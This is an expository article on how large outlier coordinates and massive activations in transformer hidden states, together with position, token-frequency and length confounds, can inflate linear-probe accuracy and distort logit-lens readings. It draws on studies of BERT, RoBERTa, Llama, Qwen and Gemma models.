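# How outlier dimensions mislead linear probes and the logit lens

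## Hidden states, the two reading methods and the outliers in them

Interpretability researchers use linear probes and the logit lens to study what a language model represents partway through its computation. Both methods use the long vectors of numbers that a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes for each piece of a text. A few entries of these vectors are far larger than the rest, in some models by a factor of ten thousand or more. These outliers can let a probe score well for the wrong reason and can change the words the logit lens displays.

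### The residual stream and its normalisation

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The largest GPT-2 model has vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that for a whole layer

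$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The vector that accumulates in this way at each token position is the residual stream, and its value $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state of that layer. Since layers only add, a large number that an early layer writes into one coordinate stays there until a later layer adds a number of the opposite sign.

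In most current models the blocks read a normalised copy of the residual stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm for this and the Llama models use RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ coordinates of that one vector, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns the gains $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ in training. Both formulas divide every coordinate by a single number computed from the whole vector, so one very large coordinate affects all the others.

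After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Two ways of reading a hidden state

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a property from hidden states. To train one, a researcher runs many texts through the model, collects the hidden states of one layer, labels each with the property (say, whether the word is plural) and fits the probe. The technique came to language models from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio used linear probes on the intermediate layers of image classifiers in 2016, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

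A recent example is the work of Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, who probed 25 models for the base form of a word ("walk" for "walked") and for its grammatical form. They stacked the hidden states as the rows of a matrix $X$, coded the labels as a matrix $Y$, and computed the weights of the probe in one step:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the fit penalises large weights. For English, their linear probes predicted grammatical form with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every depth. But the formula contains nothing specific to grammar. The fit gives weight to any coordinates that help predict the label, so a high score alone shows only that the hidden state predicts the label.

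The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*, on the observation that GPT-2 already contains a map from its last hidden state to the vocabulary, and that nothing stops one from applying the map earlier. In the notation of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023),

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

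where LayerNorm is the model's own final normalisation (RMSNorm in models that use it). The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers, so the formula amounts to setting those updates to zero and decoding what is left.

The lens often gave sensible results on GPT-2. Very early layers tended to give nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the network the model's final top prediction usually ranked high. After the fragment "an aut", an intermediate layer gave "oreceptor", while the final output was "oregressive". But nostalgebraist cautions that the lens shows only some of what is going on. In another example from the post, a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The lens showed the second "plasma" only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried some trace of the word all along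 to copy it.

### Massive activations and persistent outliers

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates. The term covers two patterns, which differ in the tokens they affect.

A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a fixed coordinate but only at particular tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, counted a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B they found such values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, which in a short sentence makes four values out of about 40,000. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at punctuation marks and at words like "and"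 and "of". Their size hardly depends on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

Massive activations also follow a typical pattern across a model's layers. In LLaMA2-7B they appear all at once in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced this pattern in several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the extreme values, the residual connection carries them forward, and one or a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-4B the values arise in layer 7, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The massive activations have therefore largely disappeared by the time such a model applies the final normalisation in its usual place at the end, but a probe or lens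 on a middle layer receives them at full size.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger to a single coordinate of that block's input. The token's meaning matters little. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 99.77% developed massive activations. Tokens with massive activations are usually also sink tokens, which receive a large share of attention regardless of the text's content. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in GPT-2 Medium receives 52% of all attention.

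A persistent outlier, by contrast, is extreme at most tokens. Tim Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to coordinates of this sort in 2022 because they make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. They called a coordinate an "outlier feature" if its magnitude was above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens. That magnitude threshold is much lower than the one for massive activations. The 6% requirement is also looser than "most tokens", so an outlier feature need not be a persistent outlier. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the same criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, none of which had massive activations.

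The separation may be less clear in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates stood out at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token. They also trained a GPT-2-type model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its largest value, averaged over layers, was about 56,800 at the first token and still about 7,050 at the others.

### How large, and in which models

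In the most systematic survey, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 recent models and recorded the largest activation in each model. It was in the residual stream in 22 models, and 20 models met the criterion for massive activations. The table compares some of their figures with those Sun, Chen and colleagues reported for LLaMA2 and Mixtral.

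| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Ratio, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 3,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 24,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | 5,600 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 |
| gemma-2-9b | 1,656 | 1.5 | 1,100 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, because the medians for LLaMA2 and Mixtral cover a whole hidden state, while the others cover only the token with the peak. Still, model size is clearly a poor predictor of how large the outliers get. The smallest maximum in the survey was 122, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the other Qwen3.5 models also stayed below 1,000. Gemma 3 is at the opposite end. Its values exceed what the common 16-bit number format can hold (about 65,500) and have produced infinities in practice,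 according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The pattern across layers also varies. Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss show the sudden jump and long plateau, while in Gemma and Qwen3.5 the peak grows more gradually and often comes late.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has a huge peak, but the other coordinates at the same token are also large, so the peak falls short of 1,000 times the median. A strict definition of "massive" would therefore exclude this model, even though the absolute values still matter for a probe or a lens.

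Li and Subramani found the same peak in their probing data, with a maximum near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B also has massive activations, since nearly every token develops them when it comes first in the text. The difference probably comes from sampling. Li and Subramani collected hidden states at the words they wanted to classify, and Llama models begin each text with a special start marker, so no word of the sentence is in first position. Qwen3-4B has no such marker. If Qwen2.5-1.5B also lacks one, the opening word of a sentence is the first token, and its massive activation enters the data. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, whether a probing data set contains massive activations depends on which tokens the researcher picks as well as on the model.

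### Why single coordinates, and what causes them

We might expect some directions in the residual stream to carry large values, but it is surprising that they line up with single coordinates. Apart from details of normalisation, every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. Rotating the whole space and applying matching rotations to those matrices would therefore give a model that computes exactly the same function in different coordinates. If the choice of coordinates were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread over all of them, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each, or about 3% for $d = 1{,}280$.

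Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks the symmetry in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. It equals 3 for a normal distribution, the value expected if the coordinates are arbitrary, and rises when a few values dominate. LayerNorm was one possible cause, because its gains act on single coordinates. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, but the heavy tails remained. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in the forward pass were not the cause either.

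The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The usual choice, Adam, rescales each weight's update using running averages of that weight's own gradient, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the most likely cause but said they had not proved it.

Kaul and colleagues tested the suspicion more directly by training small GPT-2-type models with different optimisers. Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, while plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such rescaling, gave 3.2. However, the model trained with plain gradient descent predicted text worse, even after eight times as much training. They then built OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing the averages and rotates the resulting step back. This reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 with almost no loss in prediction quality.

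They also changed the attention mechanism. Ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax allows all of a head's weights to be close to 0. The next table gives the kurtosis for models of 130 million parameters with neither change, with one, and with both.

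| Training | GPT-2 type, first token | GPT-2 type, later tokens | Llama type, first token | Llama type, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 type, the softmax change mainly lowers the first-token extremes, and OrthoAdam mainly lowers the persistent ones. In the Llama type, OrthoAdam had no effect alone and worked only in combination with the softmax change. OrthoAdam also failed to remove the outliers in a GPT-2-type model whose RMSNorm kept a separate gain for each coordinate. The optimiser is therefore the most likely main cause of persistent outliers, though other factors contribute. Some evidence at larger scale supports this. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter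 model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without Adam, and that model lacked the usual outliers.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, attribute them to softmax attention and argue that they help attention heads scale down unneeded updates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues emphasise where normalisation is placed. In 7-billion-parameter models they trained, an extra normalisation at the output of each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without making prediction worse.

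Vemula (2026) had less success with a different intervention. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* gave small models a second residual stream, reserved for the output, to test whether outliers exist only because one stream has to hold both intermediate results and the output. Outliers still appeared in the new stream. Its dominant coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model, but was about 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. The standard model's dominant coordinate was only 1.01 times as large at the first token, so it looks more like what this report calls a persistent outlier. The test is suggestive at best, because each design was trained only once and the models had at most 290 million parameters.

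Anyone who studies an existing model has to work with its outliers, whatever their cause. Deleting them while the model runs is not a solution, because the model relies on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's predictions collapsed. Performance stayed the same when the activations were set to their average values instead, so the model uses them as constants.

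Suppose a probe on a middle layer of such a model predicts a concept with 90% accuracy, and the largest coordinates also vary with a token's position or frequency. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe relies on the concept or on these other properties. Similarly, if the logit lens ranks a certain word first at the same layer, after a normalisation whose divisor comes mostly from one or two coordinates, the ranking alone doesn't show what information the lens decoded.

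## Position and token frequency as shortcuts for a probe

A probe can score well without using the intended concept if an outlier dimension varies with a token's position or frequency and the label correlates with the same property. The outlier dimension then predicts the label, and if the fit gives it weight, the probe succeeds whether or not the hidden state contains the concept. The dimension's scale makes such a fit more likely, because a large value needs only a small weight to change the output. Position or frequency is then a confound, a variable that correlates with the label and that the probe can use in place of the concept.

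Size alone is not enough. A coordinate can be enormous and still predict nothing if it has the same value at every token.

### The accuracy available from position alone

Suppose a probe predicts whether each token in a 20-token sentence belongs to the grammatical subject. English subjects usually come early. In this invented example, 80% of the tokens at positions 1 to 5 belong to the subject, but only 10% of those at positions 6 to 20 do. An average sentence then has 5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.1 = 5.5 subject tokens, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 72.5% of the time.

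Now suppose that one outlier dimension is about 60 at the first five positions and about 20 afterwards. A probe with a weight of 0.1 on this coordinate, a bias of −4 and no other weights outputs +2 for early tokens and −2 for late ones. If a positive output means "yes", its accuracy is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.8 + 15 \times 0.9}{20} = \frac{17.5}{20} = 87.5\%$$

This probe uses no grammatical information. If a researcher trains a probe on all coordinates and gets 90%, the relevant baseline is 87.5%, not 72.5% or 50%. Using a different metric doesn't help much. The AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, is 0.83 for the position-only probe and 0.5 for guessing.

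A massive activation would help a probe much less here, because it would mark only the first token. A probe that predicts "yes" at the first token and "no" everywhere else is right 75.5% of the time, 3 percentage points better than always predicting "no". In general, if the first token has the label with probability $p$ and "no" is the better guess elsewhere, the accuracy gain in texts of $n$ tokens is $(2p-1)/n$. For $p = 0.8$, that is 15 points in texts of 4 tokens and 0.3 points in texts of 200.

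The same arithmetic applies to frequency, with frequent and rare tokens in place of early and late ones. How much a real outlier dimension can contribute therefore depends on how closely it follows position or frequency. Most research on this question concerns two older models.

### Position in BERT and RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in hidden words. To represent word order, they add a learned vector for each position, called a positional embedding, to the token vector at the input. They also apply LayerNorm to the residual stream itself after each block, whereas GPT-2 and Llama normalise only a copy. The hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa therefore already include LayerNorm's learned gains and offsets.

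Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran 10,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 10,000 questions from Quora through BERT and RoBERTa and found persistent outliers in both models. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.6% of all hidden states. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the largest value in every hidden state, and coordinate 77 had the smallest in 88.2%.

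The same coordinates stand out in the positional embeddings. In BERT, only the embedding for the first position has an extreme value at coordinate 557. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the largest value in 99.8% of the positional embeddings from the fourth position on.

To test the connection with position, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on SST-2 to predict a token's position from its hidden state. Each layer had its own probe, a matrix of 768 coordinates by 300 positions. Accuracy was almost perfect on the lowest three layers and declined further up. They then measured how much each coordinate contributed to the prediction:

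$$c(i) = |w_i\, v_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is the probe's weight for coordinate $i$ and $v_i$ is the value of that coordinate. They preferred this product to the weight alone because a large weight has little effect on a coordinate whose values are near zero. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the highest contribution at every layer. In RoBERTa, coordinates 77 and 588 had the highest contributions, with 588 first at every layer.

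Luo and colleagues also trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with positional embeddings and one without. In the first model, coordinate 81 held the largest value in 82.6% of hidden states. The second had no such outlier. They concluded that the outliers are tied directly to positional information.

Both parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. The position probe had no bias term, so its score for position $k$ was simply

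$$s_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, v_i$$

If some coordinate $j$ has the same value $c$ at every token, the term $w_{kj}\,c$ adds a fixed amount to the score for position $k$, as a bias would. This probe badly needed a bias because every sentence has a first token, few have a fiftieth, and no SST-2 sentence reaches 300. The fit must therefore lower the scores of rare and unused positions for every token, and a large, nearly constant coordinate is the easiest way to do that.

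Multiplying a probe's weight by a coordinate's value can overstate how much that coordinate helps the probe distinguish tokens. Suppose an outlier dimension varies only between −10.1 and −9.9 and has a weight of 0.5. It contributes about −5 to the score, but its variation between tokens changes the score by at most 0.1. An ordinary coordinate that varies between −0.5 and 0.5, with a weight of 1, contributes at most 0.5 in magnitude but can change the score by up to 1, ten times as much as the outlier dimension. Multiplying each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation instead would show that the ordinary coordinate has the larger effect.

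Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values "show little variance across vectors". This makes the bias explanation likely, but it is still an inference because they report no probe with a bias term. The change in coordinate 557 between the input and the first LayerNorm's output also fits this explanation. At the input, an extreme value there marks the first position. After the first LayerNorm, whose gains are the same for all positions, nearly every token has an extreme value there, so it no longer identifies the first position. Smaller differences between positions may survive.

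The retraining has a different problem because the two models differed greatly in how well they predicted words. The model with positional embeddings reached a perplexity of 4.3, about as uncertain as a choice among 4.3 equally likely words, while the model without them reached 354.0. Luo and colleagues point out that an encoder without positional embeddings treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, so it could learn little about context. The outliers may be missing because the model learned so little, rather than because it lacked positions in particular. A fairer test compares models that predict about equally well, as Vemula did in the two-stream experiment. Outliers can also arise without positional embeddings, as they do in Llama models, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks and add no position vector to the residual stream.

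### What happened when the outliers were gone

Luo and colleagues also produced the best evidence against a general worry about probes. They set the outlier dimensions to zero, averaged the hidden states of each text, and trained linear classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, which have two classes, and SST-5, which has five. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best layer.

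| Data set | BERT, intact | BERT, outlier zeroed | RoBERTa, intact | RoBERTa, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| IMDB | 86.8 | 86.4 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| SST-5 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The largest change is half a point, and RoBERTa's results improve slightly. These probes did not depend on the outlier dimensions, so such dimensions do not necessarily contribute to the score of every probe on a model that has them.

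However, a probe could gain little from the shortcut on these tasks. A review's sentiment has no obvious connection to token position, and averaging mixes all positions together. The result therefore doesn't show how a probe behaves when the label falls mostly on early tokens. Even then, zeroing one or two coordinates might change little, because the probe could infer position from the remaining 766 or so.

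The outliers made more difference when there was no training. Luo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between sentences' averaged hidden states and compared the scores with human judgments. On the STS-B benchmark, zeroing the outliers raised the rank correlation from 0.586 to 0.631 for BERT and from 0.566 to 0.606 for RoBERTa. Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so a large coordinate always counts in full, whereas a trained probe can give it a weight near zero if it doesn't help.

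### Token frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) instead linked outliers to token frequency. They studied coordinates with unusually large LayerNorm parameters whose removal badly damaged the model. In RoBERTa these were again 77 and 588. In BERT they were 308 and 381, not 557, probably because the two teams used different versions of the model. Luo and colleagues found that the outlier coordinates change from one training run to another.

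Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT and recorded the value of each outlier dimension at each token. They correlated these values with the token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation peaked at about 0.5, far higher than for randomly chosen dimensions. It was highest in layers 4 to 6 for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308. After they fine-tuned the model on a specific task, the peak fell to about 0.3.

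A correlation of 0.5 means that frequency accounts for a quarter of the variance in the coordinate, which makes the coordinate a modest shortcut. Suppose the label also correlates at 0.5 with frequency and is otherwise unrelated to the outlier dimension. The coordinate and the label then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If each of them splits the tokens in half, a probe on this coordinate alone reaches 62.5% accuracy, compared with 75% if the coordinate followed frequency perfectly.

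The correlation of 0.5 may also come largely from a few tokens. "The" and the comma occur thousands of times more often than most words, so the most common tokens would dominate a correlation computed on raw frequencies, which Puccetti and colleagues appear to have used. An outlier dimension could then separate "the" from everything else but barely distinguish frequent nouns from rare ones.

Frequency and position are hard to separate in BERT because the special markers that start and end each input are also among the most frequent tokens. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the analysis without these markers and found the same overall pattern, so the markers alone do not explain the correlation.

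They then trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text to look for a causal connection. They tested each model on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, before and after removing its most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outlier removed |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| A separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
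| A separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Evening out the frequencies nearly eliminated the damage, which supports the idea that frequent tokens help produce the outliers. But replacing tokens also made the text less coherent and the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the effect. Making separators roughly ten times rarer did not weaken the outlier. The damage became much greater, perhaps because this model relied on one outlier instead of two. The experiment measured how much a model depends on an outlier dimension, not how well a probe could read frequency from it.

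Although Puccetti and colleagues disagree with Luo and colleagues, they suggest that both position and token frequency may play a role. The two outliers in each model matter most at different depths.

They also mention a 2021 study by Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta, which found the same coordinates especially relevant in several linguistic probing tasks. This is the closest the older literature comes to showing that probes use these coordinates as shortcuts. But the coordinates might have been relevant because they track frequency, because they served as a bias, or because they hold linguistic information.

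Frequency is a plausible confound for many linguistic labels, since function words are more frequent than nouns and proper names are often rare. Similarly, a probe for grammaticality might detect how probable a sentence is. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), all the models assigned higher probability, on average, to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical counterparts.

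A probe may also get information about token frequency from outside the outlier dimensions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that rare words occupy regions of BERT's embedding space that are easier to identify than those of common words. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds separately that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens in a model's output. The correlations in BERT instead concern the input token, which is what matters for a probe on word properties.

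### When a massive activation enters a probe's data

Unlike BERT's outliers, the massive activations in current decoder models are mostly either present or absent, and their size hardly depends on the text. Shi and colleagues found that, once the massive activation has appeared, the first token's whole hidden state points in almost the same direction for every text. A probe can therefore use the coordinate to identify the first token almost perfectly, but not to tell the fifth token from the fiftieth. In models that also have massive activations at delimiters, a probe can also use it to detect the first full stop or line break.

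Whether a probe can use this switch depends on which tokens the researcher collects. The cases below are inferences from where massive activations occur. None of the studies discussed here measured how these activations affect a probe.

If every token of a text is a separate example, the first token is one example in $n$, and the possible gain in accuracy shrinks as the text gets longer, as calculated above. First tokens can still have a large effect on the variance of the data. Li and Subramani found that in models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. A coordinate equally large in every example would add nothing to the variance, so their result fits the earlier suggestion that only some of their words were first tokens.

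Mean pooling, which averages over all tokens of a text, creates a less obvious shortcut. If the outlier dimension is $M$ at one token and close to zero at the others, its average is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{M}{n}$$

The coordinate's value at the first token is nearly constant, so its average over all tokens depends almost entirely on the length of the text. With $M = 2{,}557$, the average size of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, this average is about 256 for a text of 10 tokens and about 26 for a text of 100 tokens. Mean pooling therefore turns a coordinate that carries no information about the text into a measure of its length. If, for instance, the deceptive answers in a data set tend to be longer than the honest ones, a probe can separate many of them with this coordinate alone.

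Averaging a linear probe's scores gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and then scoring the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores for mean pooling. It also uses attention pooling, in which a learned vector determines how much weight each token receives. If that vector has a component of only 0.01 along the outlier dimension, the first token's value of 2,557 in that dimension shifts its score by about 26 before the softmax, enough to give that token practically all the weight or none. With all the weight on the first token, the probe would receive nearly the same input for every text, so training should push that token's weight towards zero. This applies only if the researcher includes the first token in the pooling.

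In a very short prompt, the token of interest may be the first token. Suppose a researcher feeds single words to a model without a start marker and takes the hidden state at the last token of each word. That token is also the first token, and so carries the massive activation, only if the tokenizer leaves the word whole. Common words usually form one token and rare words are more often split, so the presence of the massive activation correlates with word frequency.

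A probe on the last token of an ordinary prompt normally avoids massive activations, because that token is neither the first token nor the first delimiter. One-sentence prompts are an exception in some models. In LLaMA2-7B, the full stop that ends the sentence carries a massive activation if it is the first full stop in the prompt. If some prompts contain an earlier full stop, for example in an abbreviation, their final one probably doesn't carry it. Punctuation then affects the largest coordinate of the probe's input.

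Adding a start marker can change which tokens have massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that without the marker, Mistral-7B has its massive activation at the first full stop, not at the first token. Adding the marker at the front moved the activation to it. Sun and colleagues made the same comparison for LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* did so for the Gemma models.

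| Model | Without a start marker | With a start marker |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | First token and first full stop or line break | Same places, so the marker takes over as first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | First token, punctuation marks, words like "and" | Some move to the marker |
| Mistral-7B | First full stop | The marker, and no longer the first full stop |
| Gemma-7B, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | None observed | Present |
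| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 12B) | Present, but much smaller | Present |

Leaving the marker out of the probe's data therefore removes the main source of massive activations in Mistral-7B, but in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop still has them.

Training also seems to matter. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model whose training texts always began with the marker lost its attention sink when the researchers removed the marker. A model trained without the marker formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. But *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that Llama models can rebuild the sink without the marker in their first few layers. Both studies examined attention, not activations, so for a probe, finding the largest coordinates in the collected data is safer than inferring them from the model's family.

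### Measurements in recent models

There is little direct evidence that probes of large models exploit outlier dimensions. Recent studies have measured how much a probe gains from position or length, but they did not compare the probe's scores with and without the outlier dimensions on a label that correlates with position or token frequency.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step, then copied single hidden states from these solutions into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state alone, whether the copy would lead to the correct answer. States from early in a solution succeed more often, so the probe could score well from position alone.

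To measure how well position alone predicts the labels, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among all states at the same position and trained a second probe on the shuffled labels. This kept the success rate at each position the same, so the probe could learn only from position. Averaged over 25 tasks, this control reached an AUROC of 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, while the real probes reached 0.836 and 0.796. Position alone therefore explains only a small part of the real probes' performance.

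Results on individual tasks vary around the average. On a task with multi-step arithmetic, Llama's real probe scored 0.879, and subtracting the reported difference of 0.180 gives 0.699 for the control. Position alone therefore covers more than half of the distance between guessing and the real probe, which would be a good reason for concern if this were the only task studied.

However, these figures provide little evidence about outlier dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas used only tokens that the model had generated, so the data never included the first token of the prompt. They also standardised every coordinate, partly to keep a few high-variance ones from dominating the fit. The probe must have used mainly other parts of the hidden state to predict position.

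In *How Much is Left?* (2026), linear probes on Qwen3-4B predicted how many tokens remained in the model's answer to a maths problem. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third, and settled at around 80 tokens in the upper third. A signal that only marks the first token cannot provide such a count. A probe whose label changes over the course of an answer may therefore rely on position-like information even in a model without massive activations.

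Some researchers remove the position shortcut when they build the data. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a model read lists of objects in boxes, and the researchers shuffled the objects between list positions from one prompt to the next so that position did not predict which object a box contained. Others compare their results with predictors that have no access to the hidden state. One such baseline in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an indicator for the first token of a transcript, which is the same information that a massive activation supplies.

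Text length can be a much stronger confound than position was in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover the number of propositions in a sentence from its embedding, a single vector that represents the whole sentence. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the correct number, higher than two of the three probes. The best probe reached 0.827. After the researchers controlled for length, token count had no predictive value left, but the probes still correlated at 0.40 to 0.49. The probes had picked up real information about propositions, but the raw correlations greatly overstated how much. The study did not examine whether the embeddings stored length in an outlier dimension, which mean pooling could cause.

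When a confound matches the label exactly, no analysis of the same data can separate the two. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning, taking the examples of each type from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate. After the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options, and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

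In Sahoo and colleagues' data, each type of reasoning corresponds to one benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark also removes information about the type of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe detected only the format of the tasks. Controlling for position would have the same problem if every positive example were a first token and every negative example a later one. The control can only work if the data contain both labels at the same positions.

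## How scaling and regularisation decide which coordinates a probe uses

Position or token frequency can mislead a probe only if the fit puts weight on the coordinates that carry them. How easily this happens depends partly on the fitting method, because many common methods favour coordinates with large variance.

### When scale makes no difference

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is linear regression without a penalty, and it picks the weights and bias that minimise the total squared error. If a researcher multiplies one coordinate by 1,000, dividing its weight by 1,000 restores the old predictions exactly, so the refitted probe predicts the same as before. Logistic regression without a penalty behaves the same way, provided that a single set of weights fits best.

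Scale matters when the fit includes a penalty on large weights, when the optimiser stops before it reaches the best fit, or when no single best fit exists. The last case arises easily, because a data set may have fewer examples than the hidden state has coordinates. Many sets of weights then fit the training labels perfectly, and least-squares software usually returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose one coordinate always equals 100 times the label in the training data and another always equals the label. The smallest weights that reproduce the label are 100/10,001 for the first coordinate and 1/10,001 for the second. The first coordinate supplies 99.99% of every prediction, although both are equally informative.

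Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RAPTOR* that labelled hidden states are often nearly linearly separable. If a logistic regression probe separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the fitted weights depend on the penalty or on when the optimiser stops.

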